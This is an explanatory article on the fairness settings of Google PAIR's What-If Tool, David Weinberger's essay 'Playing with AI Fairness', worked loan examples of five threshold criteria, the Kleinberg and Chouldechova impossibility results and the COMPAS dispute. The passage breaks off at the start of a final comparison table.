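# Fairness criteria in Google's What-If Tool and the essay "Playing with AI Fairness"

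## The What-If Tool, its makers and the essay

The What-If Tool is an open-source program for examining machine-learning models, which learn from past cases to make predictions about new ones. Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) released it in September 2018. Users can load a trained model and some data, edit values and see how the predictions change, without writing code. The tool can also apply fairness criteria to groups of people. For example, if a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay, the tool can adjust the score needed for approval so that the results for men and women satisfy one of five criteria: group unaware, group thresholds, demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal accuracy.

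Within days of the release, PAIR published David Weinberger's essay about those five options on the tool's website. *Playing with AI Fairness* presents them as the views of five experts who advise a mortgage lender and cannot agree. Weinberger, an independent author and PAIR's writer in residence, did not build the tool. His task was to give an outsider's view of the group's research, and his byline includes the statement "He speaks for himself". The essay is therefore good evidence of what Weinberger thought about fairness, but weaker evidence of what Google's engineers thought or how their software behaves.

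The essay's page is undated, but on September 14, 2018, Weinberger wrote in *Five types of AI fairness* (2018), a post on his site Joho the Blog, that PAIR had "just posted" it. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also lists the essay under that month. He was then about six weeks into a six-month part-time residency. The essay's opinions are his own, but he admitted that the definitions had given him trouble and that several Google developers, "especially James Wexler", had helped him through them.

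Wexler, a software engineer at Google AI, announced the tool on September 11, 2018, in a post titled *The What-If Tool* (2018), where he credited the interface design to Mahima Pushkarna and some of the visualisation work to Jimbo Wilson. A year later, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) gave the fullest account of the design in *The What-If Tool*. Their co-authors were Wilson, Tolga Bolukbasi, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, all at Google Research.

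### Looking at a model from outside

The tool treats a model as a black box, feeding in cases and reading off predictions without inspecting the model's internals. Wexler and colleagues chose this design partly because people often have no access to those internals, and partly because it makes the tool work with almost any model. As a result, a user can find out that a model treats two groups differently without finding out which part of the model is responsible. Wexler and colleagues list the use of internal information as future work.

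The program first ran inside TensorBoard, the web dashboard for Google's TensorFlow machine-learning library, and later also in the notebooks where data scientists write and run code. It has three tabs. In the "Datapoint Editor" a user can raise one applicant's income and rerun the prediction, or find the most similar person who received the opposite prediction. The "Features" tab summarises the data. The five criteria are in the "Performance + Fairness" tab.

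In this tab, the user first names the ground truth, which is the recorded outcome used to judge whether a prediction is right. The user then picks a feature to divide the data into slices, which are subsets that share a value for that feature, such as all women. Combining two features gives finer slices, such as Black women. The authors took this kind of comparison from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality. For each slice, the tab shows the accuracy and the kinds of error. All of this happens in the memory of the user's machine, so sensitive records don't have to go to a server, but this also limited the data to roughly 100,000 rows on an ordinary laptop in 2019.

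### The loan page of 2016

The fairness tab clearly builds on *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive web page that Wattenberg, Viégas and Moritz Hardt published in 2016 about a bank that uses a single credit score to decide on loans. The page accompanied a technical paper by Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who had shown that for essentially any scoring system one can efficiently find cut-offs that meet certain fairness criteria.

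Readers of the page saw two simulated populations, "blue" and "orange", as rows of dots along the score scale. They could drag a cut-off for each group and watch the loans, the defaults and the bank's profit change. The two groups were equally likely to repay, but their scores were distributed differently, and this difference alone could lead a lending rule to disadvantage one group. When the bank chose the most profitable single cut-off for both groups, orange applicants got fewer loans, and creditworthy orange applicants were less likely to get one than creditworthy blue applicants. When it gave both groups loans at the same rate, creditworthy blue applicants were at a disadvantage.

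Four buttons on the loan page set the cut-offs according to preset strategies. Three of these (group unaware, demographic parity and equal opportunity) appear under the same names in the What-If Tool. The fourth, "max profit", sets each group's cut-off to whichever earns the most, which is essentially what the tool calls group thresholds. Of the tool's strategies, only equal accuracy has no counterpart on the loan page.

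Wexler and colleagues say that a significant motivation for the tool was to generalise the work in the 2016 loan page. (They credit that work to Hardt, Viégas and Wattenberg, although the entry in their bibliography is the Hardt, Price and Srebro paper.) Wattenberg and Viégas co-wrote both the loan page and the tool's paper, and the loan page thanks Wilson. The loan page's buttons worked on one invented set of borrowers, whereas the tool automatically computes thresholds for whatever yes/no model and data the user brings, and for slices by any recorded feature. Other software of the time, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, could also calculate fairness measures, but Wexler and colleagues considered their tool different because users could adjust thresholds interactively, after training, to improve those measures.

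The first example in Wexler's launch post is a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The demonstration divides the faces by whether the person has brown hair and sets the two groups' thresholds for equal opportunity. Wexler's team deliberately left one group of people out of the training data so that users could discover the resulting bias. He warned that judging fairness depends on the wider context, and called the demonstration "a useful quantitative starting point".

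### Thresholds, outcomes and rates

Everything on the fairness tab depends on a threshold classifier. This kind of model gives each case a score, say between 0 and 1, and a simple rule turns the score into a decision. The classification threshold is the lowest score at which a case goes into the positive class, which in lending is "approve the loan". With a threshold of 0.6, an applicant who scores 0.61 gets the loan and one who scores 0.59 does not. Moving the threshold changes decisions without retraining the model, so even someone with no control over the scoring system can do it.

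Every decision then has one of four outcomes:

- A true positive is an approved applicant who repays.
- A false positive is an approved applicant who defaults.
- A true negative is a refused applicant who would have defaulted.
- A false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid.

The four counts make up a confusion matrix, and the tab shows one for each slice. Real lenders can rarely fill in all four, because they don't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The examples here assume that the outcome is known for everyone.

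In an invented slice of 100 applicants, 60 would repay and 40 would default. At a threshold of 0.6, the model approves 50 people, of whom 45 repay and 5 default. At a threshold of 0.4, it approves 20 more people, of whom 9 repay and 11 default.

| Rate | Definition | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group whose ground truth is positive | 60% | 60% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the model puts in the positive class | 50% | 70% |
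| True positive rate | Among those whose ground truth is positive, the share predicted positive | 75% | 90% |
| False positive rate | Among those whose ground truth is negative, the share predicted positive | 12.5% | 40% |
| Precision | Among those predicted positive, the share whose ground truth is positive | 90% | 77% |
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are correct | 80% | 78% |

The base rate stays the same because it depends only on the applicants, not the model. The selection rate and both error-related rates below it rise as the threshold falls, because more good and bad borrowers get loans. Precision and the true positive rate are easy to confuse, since both have the 45 successful borrowers as the numerator. Precision divides by the number of applicants the bank approved, which gives the share of loans that will be repaid, as the bank wants to know. The true positive rate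 divides by the number who would have repaid, which is closer to what a creditworthy applicant wants to know.

The better threshold depends on what the errors cost. Wattenberg and colleagues assumed that the bank earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. On those figures, the threshold of 0.6 earns $10,000 from the invented slice, and the threshold of 0.4 earns $5,000. The What-If Tool represents these costs with a cost ratio, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. For this bank, the ratio is 700/300, or about 2.3. Users set the ratio. At its default value of 1, both errors count equally, and the tool looks for the threshold with the highest accuracy.

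Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the tab on US census data, with models that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. At a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the models are more accurate for women than for men, but they also put far fewer women in the high-income class, a difference that overall accuracy can hide. The base rate of high income in the data is also lower for women, and the confusion matrices cannot show whether the models only reflect this inequality or help to continue it.

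### The audience the makers wanted and the one they got

In the launch post, Wexler wrote that PAIR aimed to make it easier for "a broad set of people" to examine and debug machine-learning systems. According to Wexler and colleagues, the team first had data journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind, among others. The tool requires a trained model and a dataset, however, and few activists have either. After testing, the team designed instead for people with some experience of machine learning: computer science students, data scientists, product managers and practitioners. The ethicists, activists and customer advocates on Weinberger's imaginary panel are much closer to the audience the team first had in mind.

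The team developed the tool over 15 months with several rounds of feedback. It recruited four teams and eight individuals at Google who were already building TensorFlow models for the internal study. The participants set up an early version with their own models and talked through what they were doing as they explored. They then used it in their daily work for two to three weeks before an interview. After the public release, the team ran a workshop for five novices who brought their own data. A second workshop, at Harvard, drew more than 70 people from the local data science community, who worked through prepared demonstrations and could fill in a survey afterwards.

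In an early design of the fairness tab, moving a threshold immediately rearranged all the data points on the screen. Designers usually recommend this kind of immediate response, but users found the constant motion confusing and slow. The team replaced the moving points with confusion matrices and curves that plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and users preferred the new version.

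These studies tested whether people could use the software and learn things with it, not whether it helped anyone choose a fairness criterion more wisely. Two of the three case studies that Wexler and colleagues report are about engineers at a large technology company who found bugs. Both engineers were working with regression models, which predict a quantity, so the five criteria, which need a yes/no decision, did not apply.

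The third case did involve fairness. A group of MIT students trained a model on more than 150,000 records of Boston police stops from 2011 to 2015 to predict whether an officer would search or frisk the person stopped. Using the Datapoint Editor, they found that changing only the officer's identity often flipped the prediction. To their surprise, the officer's identity mattered more than the age, gender or race of the person stopped. They then compared racial groups on the fairness tab and concluded that white people had "the most advantage", Asian people a significant disadvantage and Black people a slight one.

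The officer finding is striking and easy to check, but the ranking of groups is harder to interpret. The positive class in this model is being frisked, which people want to avoid, so a high true positive rate is not a benefit as it is for loan applicants. The ground truth is what the officers did, so a "correct" prediction means that the model matched the police, whether or not the search was justified. The tool computes the same rates whatever the labels stand for, and users have to notice the difference themselves.

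### Where the tool stands in 2026

PAIR kept improving the tool for about two years after the paper, then development slowed. Version 1.8.0, in January 2021, handled ten times as many data points. In November 2022 the team told a user on its Google Groups mailing list that it had "no plans to add new features such as this". In 2023 TensorBoard's developers called the What-If Tool plug-in "unsupported" in their notes for version 2.13. To avoid errors from an incompatible library, they redirected its users to another PAIR program, the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT).

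LIT began as a tool for language models, and the L originally stood for "Language". It adopted the What-If Tool's fairness settings before the redirect. Wexler announced in *New features and new data modalities in LIT* (2021) that version 0.4 could handle tables and images, and could show how constraints such as demographic parity change the best thresholds for different slices. Google PAIR's *Components and Features*, the LIT documentation, presents LIT as a replacement for the What-If Tool on tabular data. LIT's threshold module has the cost ratio, again with a default of 1, and all five options: one best threshold for the whole dataset, a separate best threshold for each subset, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy.

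Neither program has had a recent release. In November 2026, the newest version of the *What-If Tool notebook widget* on PyPI, the public index of Python software, was still 1.8.1. PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page listed nothing newer than *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), which Google released on December 20, 2024, although the description there still mentioned "active development by a small team". Chen and Grant (2026), in *InsightBoard*, cite the older What-If Tool as a precedent for their own TensorBoard plug-in, which tracks gaps between groups while a model is still in training.

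## The five criteria and how the tool sets thresholds for them

Each of the tool's five fairness buttons uses a trained model's scores to set a classification threshold for every slice, without changing the scores. Each criterion is therefore a rule about the thresholds, or about the approvals and errors they produce. A small invented example can show how the five differ.

### Five definitions and one example

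Two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and the model sorts them into a few score bands.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| A | 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| A | 0.20 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 0.80 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| B | 0.10 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| B | 0.02 | 50 | 1 | 49 |

The bank uses a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. In group A this gives 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 10 false positives and 40 true negatives. In group B it gives 16 true positives, 4 false negatives, 4 false positives and 76 true negatives. The base rate is 50% in A and 20% in B.

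In the formulas below, TP, FN, FP and TN are these four counts within one group, n is the group's size and r is the cost ratio.

| Criterion | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Group unaware | One threshold for everyone, chosen to minimise r × FP + FN over all the data | Holds (0.5 for both, with r = 1) |
| Group thresholds | A separate threshold for each group, chosen to minimise r × FP + FN within that group | Holds (0.5 is also the best for each group, with r = 1) |
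| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / n is equal across groups | Fails (50% against 20%) |
| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) is equal across groups | Holds (80% in both) |
| Equal accuracy | (TP + TN) / n is equal across groups | Fails (80% against 92%) |

The first two criteria concern how the bank chose its thresholds, so the confusion matrices alone are not enough to check them. The other three concern the results, whatever thresholds produced them.

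Equal opportunity holds here because a creditworthy applicant has the same 80% chance of a loan in either group. Demographic parity fails because group A has 50 creditworthy applicants and group B has 20. Accuracy is higher in group B mostly because the model refuses most of its applicants, and most of them would default. Refusals make up 76 of the 92 correct predictions for that group. When base rates differ this much, some criteria cannot hold at the same time, which is the subject of the incompatibility theorems.

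*Group Fairness Metrics*, a course text, gives two common measures of how far selection rates are from parity: the largest difference between groups' rates (here 30 percentage points) and the smallest ratio between them (here 0.4). Neither measure uses the ground truth, so a bank could check for parity without knowing who would repay.

### How the cost ratio sets a threshold

The tool uses the cost ratio for all five criteria, and the first two depend on it entirely. According to Google PAIR's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds*, the tool requires a cost ratio whenever a user applies one of its optimisation strategies to a yes/no model. A medical screening test might need a ratio of 0.25, because missing a disease is worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up. The ratio might be 3 for a face-recognition door lock, because admitting a stranger is worse than making the owner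 try again. Both examples are from Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, which demonstrates the tool on American census records.

If the scores are calibrated, the threshold can be calculated directly from the ratio. Scores are calibrated when, in every group, a share s of the people given score s have a positive outcome. The invented scores above have this property, since 21 of the 30 people who score 0.70 would repay.

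Suppose an applicant has a calibrated score of s. If the bank approves her, she defaults with probability 1 − s, and a default costs r, so the expected cost is r(1 − s). If the bank refuses her, it loses a good borrower with probability s, and that error costs 1, so the expected cost is s. Approving her is at least as cheap as refusing her when

r(1 − s) ≤ s, which rearranges to s ≥ r / (1 + r).

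The best threshold is therefore r / (1 + r). It is 0.5 for a ratio of 1, 0.2 for the screening test and 0.75 for the door. For the bank on the 2016 loan page, with a ratio of 7/3, it is 0.7.

This calculation uses neither the applicant's group nor the group's base rate. With calibrated scores, the same threshold is optimal for groups A and B, so group thresholds and group unaware lead to the same decisions. On real data, the two buttons may set somewhat different thresholds even for a well-calibrated model, because the tool works from a limited sample. A wide gap is worth investigating, since it suggests that the same score means different things in different groups.

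In practice, the best thresholds can differ from the formula's, as they did in Google PAIR's census demonstration. The team trained a simple linear model on about 30,000 records from 1994 to predict high incomes, then loaded 5,000 other records into the tool. Google PAIR reports that the best threshold was 0.4 at a cost ratio of 1 and 0.77 at a ratio of 2. With calibrated scores, the best thresholds would have been 0.5 and about 0.67.

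These numbers are only weak evidence that the model is poorly calibrated. Taken at face value, they mean that people who scored around 0.4 had high incomes about half the time, and people who scored around 0.77 only about two-thirds of the time, so the model would be too confident in both directions. But the model was about 82% accurate at thresholds of both 0.4 and 0.5, so a few unusual records could have moved the optimum from one to the other. Google PAIR recommends checking such a threshold on a larger test set before using it.

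### What the essay adds to the first two criteria

The expert who defends "group unaware" fairness in Weinberger's essay says the lender should go to great lengths to remove gender, and anything that could stand in for gender, from the data. The lender should then hold men and women to the same threshold, even if every approved applicant is a man.

The button does only the second of these. According to Google PAIR's *A Tour of the What-If Tool*, the strategies in the fairness panel optimise the thresholds of slices. A model that took gender as an input would still use it after the user pressed "group unaware", and might score a woman lower than an otherwise identical man. To follow the expert's advice, the lender would have to change the data and train a new model. In their paper, Wexler and colleagues call the option "single threshold", a name that describes the button better.

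The essay's second expert wants to use group thresholds to remedy historical bias. Women more often have gaps in their work histories, for maternity leave among other reasons, and a model might give them lower scores because of these gaps. The expert would therefore accept a threshold of 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women. Wexler and colleagues don't mention history when they define this option, which sets separate thresholds "based solely on the specified cost ratio".

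The expert's reasoning and the tool's calculation can produce the same thresholds. Suppose that men's scores are calibrated but the model underrates women, so that women who score 0.3 repay as often as men who score 0.6. At a cost ratio of 1.5, the thresholds that minimize cost are then 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women. The tool would find them because the recorded repayments show that the women's scores are too low.

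The tool cannot correct bias in the records. If a lender charged women higher interest, and more of them defaulted as a result, the tool would treat those defaults as an accurate measure of women's risk. It might then give women the higher threshold. A user who presses "group thresholds" to make up for past discrimination should check which way the thresholds move, because the calculation is not designed to favor the disadvantaged group. The "max profit" button on the 2016 loan page, for example, set a higher threshold for one group than for the other.

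### How the tool searches for demographic parity

Weinberger's third expert says that under demographic parity, if 30% of the applicants are women, 30% of the approved applicants should be women too. This is equivalent to equal selection rates, because when a bank approves the same share of men and women, the approved group has the same mix as the applicants.

Many sets of thresholds satisfy it, including one that approves nobody. In October 2023 Wexler explained how the tool chooses among them, in reply to a user on its Google Groups mailing list. The user's model predicted whether people would reoffend within two years, and the user had sliced the data by race. The search runs as follows:

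1. The tool sets the first group's threshold to 0.00 and works out that group's selection rate.
2. For each other group, it finds the threshold whose selection rate comes closest to that rate.
3. It counts the errors that this set of thresholds makes across all the groups. If the cost ratio is not 1, it weights false positives and false negatives accordingly.
4. It repeats these steps with the first group's threshold at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00.
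5. It displays the set with the fewest errors, or the lowest cost.

This produces about 100 candidate sets, however many groups there are. Trying every combination of thresholds for five groups would take more than 10 billion checks. The shortcut relies on finding close matches, and Wexler mentioned no limit on how far apart the matched rates may be. If a model gives only a few distinct scores, the rates may be only roughly equal, which fits the paper's requirement of "similar percentages".

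In the invented example, the score bands allow four selection rates that match exactly. The table gives the errors for both groups together.

| Share of each group approved | False positives | False negatives | Cost at r = 1 | Cost at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 20% | 5 | 35 | 40 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 41 | 11 | 52 | 31.5 |
| 100% | 130 | 0 | 130 | 65 |

At the default ratio of 1, the lowest-cost way to reach parity is to approve 20% of each group. Group B's results don't change, but group A loses 30 loans, 21 of them to people who would have repaid, and its true positive rate falls from 80% to 38%. At a ratio of 0.5, the lowest-cost solution is to approve 50% of each group. Group A keeps its loans and 30 more people in group B get one, although 27 of them would default.

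Both results satisfy demographic parity perfectly. A user who presses the button without thinking about the cost ratio still chooses, by accepting the default, whether to take loans away from one group or give more to the other.

### Parity in the census data

In Google PAIR's census demonstration, the model at first predicted high incomes for 28% of men and 10% of women. The team asked readers to imagine the same model approving loans, though it admitted this was unrealistic. Pressing "demographic parity" raised the men's threshold to 0.78 and lowered the women's to 0.12, so that the model put 16% of each group in the positive class.

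There were many more false negatives and fewer false positives among men, and the reverse was true among women. At the imagined bank, some qualified men would lose their loans and some unqualified women would gain them.

The adjustment removed far more people from the positive class than it added. Slightly more than 3,300 of the 5,000 records were men's, so lowering the men's rate from 28% to 16% removed roughly 400 men. Raising the women's rate from 10% to 16% added only about 100 women. The share of all people in the positive class fell from about 22% to 16%.

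The gap between the thresholds is also wide. A man who scored 0.77 would be refused and a woman who scored 0.12 would be approved. If the scores were even roughly calibrated, these two people would have very different chances of a high income. Google PAIR attributes the gap to the vast difference between the male and female records in the 1994 data. Wexler and colleagues ran a similar test on 500 census records with a neural network and a linear classifier, and both models needed a higher threshold for men and a lower one for women.

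Robinson (2019), in *Building ML models for everyone*, a guide for Google Cloud users, trained a model on 1,460 houses in Ames, Iowa, to predict which ones sold for more than $160,000. She then used the tool to equalise the selection rates of houses with and without an attached garage. Houses with an attached garage needed a score of 0.99 to be classified as selling above $160,000, while those without one needed 0.52. She described this as a way to stop the garage from influencing the model's price prediction. The thresholds do equalise the overall rates, but the garage determines the classification of any house that scores between them.

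### Three accounts of equal opportunity

Equal opportunity usually means equal true positive rates, as it did on the 2016 loan page. Google's *Fairness*, a lesson in the company's machine-learning course, illustrates the idea with two groups that each have 40% of their qualified candidates admitted. Weinberger's fourth expert means the same thing when he objects to a system that approves 90% of the men who are good risks but only 40% of the women who are good risks. Robinson writes that the tool's button ensures "an equal true positive rate across data slices".

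Wexler and colleagues, who made the tool, describe this criterion differently. In their table of strategies, they require similar percentages of correct predictions "for those data points predicted as positive classifications". Read literally, this is precision, not the true positive rate.

The two readings give the same result in the invented example, because precision is also 80% in both groups. If the bank approved 12 defaulters in group B instead of 4 and made the same decisions about creditworthy applicants, the true positive rate in B would still be 16 out of 20, or 80%, so equal opportunity in the usual sense would still hold. But precision in B would drop to 16 out of 28, or 57%, so equal precision would fail.

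The paper's wording is probably a slip. Wexler and colleagues support this definition with the same citation they use for the 2016 loan page, which defines the criterion by the true positive rate. Two of them co-wrote that page. Robinson's account also agrees with the usual definition, though she did not build the tool. Users who want to be certain can press the button and calculate both rates from the confusion matrices, since only the rate the tool equalises should reliably match across groups.

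The same confusion affects the argument in Weinberger's essay. His fifth expert says that under the fourth expert's approach, the system's approvals will be wrong equally often for men and women. That is equal precision, which the fourth expert never proposed. The fifth expert then imagines that the system's rejections are wrong twice as often for women as for men, and concludes that more deserving women than men are missing out.

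This is a fair objection to equal precision, but it doesn't work against equal true positive rates. In the invented example, 20% of the people refused in group A would have repaid (10 out of 50), compared with 5% in group B (4 out of 80). These rates differ because group B contains many more people who would default. A creditworthy applicant from A is still no worse off than one from B, because the system refuses exactly one in five creditworthy people in each group.

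### What equal accuracy leaves open

The fifth expert proposes equal accuracy. Weinberger, like Wexler and colleagues, defines this as the same share of correct predictions in every group, counting approvals and refusals together. Robinson is less precise, writing that the button optimises for accuracy across the positive and negative classes without adding that accuracy must be equal across groups. On her wording alone, a reader could mistake this criterion for group thresholds with a cost ratio of 1.

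Wexler's forum reply covers only demographic parity. The tool could search for thresholds for the other two criteria in a similar way, matching true positive rates or accuracies instead of selection rates, but he did not say whether it does.

If it does, equal accuracy can produce a strange result. In the invented example, the model is 80% accurate for group A and 92% accurate for group B. No threshold is more than 80% accurate for A, so the bank has to become less accurate for B. Because 80 of the 100 people in group B would default, refusing everyone in the group is also 80% accurate. This equalises the groups with 40 errors in total, while the only other exact match, at 68% accuracy in each group, makes 64. The fifth expert wanted to protect creditworthy women from unfair refusals, but the way to satisfy her criterion with the fewest errors here is to refuse every creditworthy person in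 group B.

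## Which criteria can hold together: the impossibility results

In the two-group loan example, the bank satisfies equal opportunity but fails demographic parity and equal accuracy. A better model or a longer search for thresholds won't always let it satisfy more criteria at once, because two theorems from 2016 and 2017 show that no model can satisfy certain combinations, except in special cases. Both theorems involve criteria that have no button in the What-If Tool, so the tool's own options need a separate analysis.

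### Three conditions on a score

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that estimate each person's probability of a positive outcome. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** the scores match the actual rates of positive outcomes in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
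- **Balance for the negative class:** people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates from decisions to scores. Balance for the positive class fails, for instance, if creditworthy women score lower on average than creditworthy men.

The theorem states that scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its people with a negative outcome, and y the average score of those with a positive outcome. Calibration makes the average score in the whole group equal to p, so

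(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Balance requires the same x and the same y in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with a positive outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

In the exceptional cases, the three conditions can all hold, but they do not have to. When base rates are equal, a bank can meet all three by giving every applicant the base rate as a score, but that score does not help it tell good borrowers from bad ones. A more informative score might still fail a balance condition.

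The scores in the loan example are calibrated, and the base rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B, so at least one kind of balance has to fail, and here both do. Applicants who would repay score 0.695 on average in A and 0.656 in B. The gap is much wider among applicants who would default: they average 0.305 in A and 0.086 in B.

The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers, so a bank can't avoid the conflict by replacing its model with loan officers.

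### An identity for yes/no decisions

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for decisions made with a threshold. It follows from counting. In a group of n people, np have a positive outcome, and the model correctly approves np × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each correct approval there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong approvals by the n(1 − p) people with a negative outcome gives

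false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate.

In the loan example, precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. An applicant who would default is therefore four times as likely to get a loan in A as in B, even though the other two measures are equal across the groups.

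If base rates differ between two groups, a model that approves at least one creditworthy applicant cannot equalise precision, the true positive rate and the false positive rate all at once, unless its precision is 100%, which means neither group has any false positives.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and matched the scores to later arrest records. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would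 reoffend.

A positive prediction here means that a defendant is rated a risk, so a false positive harms the defendant. The rates below come from ProPublica's counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (rated medium or high) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
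| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica stressed the errors in COMPAS's ratings. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated medium or high. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to be rated low. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, stressed that precision was similar for both groups, with Black and white defendants rated medium or high about equally likely to reoffend. The company's *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, objected that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different base rates.

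The identity shows how both sides could be right about the numbers. With base rates of 51% and 39%, roughly equal precision rules out equal error rates. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted at higher cut-offs, so ProPublica's decision to count medium ratings did not cause it.

Base rates explain only part of the gap. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. With equal precision and true positive rates, the difference in base rates alone would have made it 1.63 times as high. The higher true positive rate for Black defendants widened the gap, though their slightly higher precision partly offset this. The theorem makes some imbalance unavoidable, but it doesn't determine which error rate must differ or require the difference to be this large.

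Chouldechova also worked out how such a gap could affect sentences. If a high-risk rating added ten months to a sentence, then among defendants who would not reoffend, the average sentence would be about 2.1 months longer for Black people than for white people, because the false positive rates differ by 21 percentage points. The harm depends on this hypothetical policy. If a high rating brought extra help instead of a penalty, the same gap would have a different effect.

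*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year file included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% in a corrected file. This distorts precision, the measure Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica reported.

### PAIR's COMPAS demonstration

PAIR offers a version of this dispute as a What-If Tool demonstration. Because COMPAS is proprietary, the demonstration uses a classifier that, according to PAIR's *Take the What-If Tool for a spin!*, "mimics the behavior" of COMPAS. It matters whether the ground truth label is COMPAS's own rating or actual reoffending.

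The code of Google's *What-If Tool on COMPAS* (2019) trains a linear model to predict the COMPAS rating from seven facts about a person, including race, age and prior offences. To look for unfairness, users following the instructions set the ground truth to the column "recidivism_within_2_years" instead of the rating, and slice the results by race. They should see similar accuracy for Black and white defendants, but a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a much higher false negative rate for white defendants, which is the pattern ProPublica found.

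If a user chose the COMPAS rating as ground truth, a "false positive" would be someone whom the stand-in rated as riskier than COMPAS did, whether or not that person reoffended. Google suggests this setting only for checking how well the stand-in copies COMPAS. The recommended column also needs some care, because the code copies it from a column called "is_recid" without applying its own two-year limit.

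Google also invites users to press the threshold buttons and see how far apart the thresholds must be for each criterion. With "medium or high risk" as the positive class, the equal opportunity button equalises the share of reoffenders flagged across groups, but no button equalises the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, which was the subject of ProPublica's best-known complaint. To equalise that share, a user would have to make "low risk" the positive class.

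### What the theorems mean for the five buttons

Neither theorem rules out meeting the criteria of any two buttons at once. The tool has no button for calibration, equal precision or equalized odds, and its buttons cannot affect whether the scores are calibrated, because they only move thresholds. A bank with calibrated scores can still approve equal shares of two groups, but it then has to treat some people with the same score differently.

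The nearest thing to a direct conflict involves demographic parity and equalized odds. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, so the difference between their selection rates is (pA − pB)(TPR − FPR). Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero:

(pA − pB)(TPR − FPR) = 0.

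A model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if the base rates are equal or it approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. In the second case, its decisions carry no information about who will repay. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give an example of this case in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. A bank receives mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. In each group, it picks 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not for closer review. Both criteria hold, but picking applications at random would have worked as well. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing base rates before enforcing demographic parity.

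Equal opportunity is weaker than equalized odds because it doesn't constrain false positive rates, so it can hold together with demographic parity even when base rates differ. In the loan example, suppose the bank approved 50 people in each group. In A, 40 of them would repay and 10 would default, while in B, 16 would repay and 34 would default. Both groups would have a selection rate of 50% and a true positive rate of 80%.

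The bank cannot get this result by moving thresholds. Approving the 50 highest-scoring people in B brings in 19 who would repay, not 16, so the bank would have to pass over some of them in favour of people with lower scores. With a threshold, a group's selection rate fixes its true positive rate. The bank has one threshold to adjust in each group and two equations to satisfy, so solutions usually occur only at isolated points. Two of these always exist: approve everyone, or approve no one. There may be others in between, but the loan example has none. (In one unusual case the criteria agree everywhere. If scores are calibrated and people at the same rank in their groups always have scores in the same ratio, equal selection rates always bring equal true positive rates.)

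Equal accuracy, by contrast, can hold together with either demographic parity or equal opportunity. The bank's accuracy is higher for group B if it approves no one (80% against 50%) and higher for group A if it approves everyone (50% against 20%). If the bank raises both selection rates together from 0% to 100%, demographic parity holds throughout, and the two accuracies must be equal at some point, provided that the scores are finely graded. The same reasoning applies to equal opportunity if the bank raises the two true positive rates together instead.

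All three of these criteria can hold only under a very specific condition. Accuracy equals 1 − p − selection rate + 2p × TPR. If the selection rates, true positive rates and accuracies all match, it follows that

(pA − pB)(2 × TPR − 1) = 0.

If the groups have different base rates, the true positive rate must be 50%, so the bank would have to reject half of all creditworthy applicants.

| Criteria | Thresholds that satisfy them when base rates differ | In the loan example |
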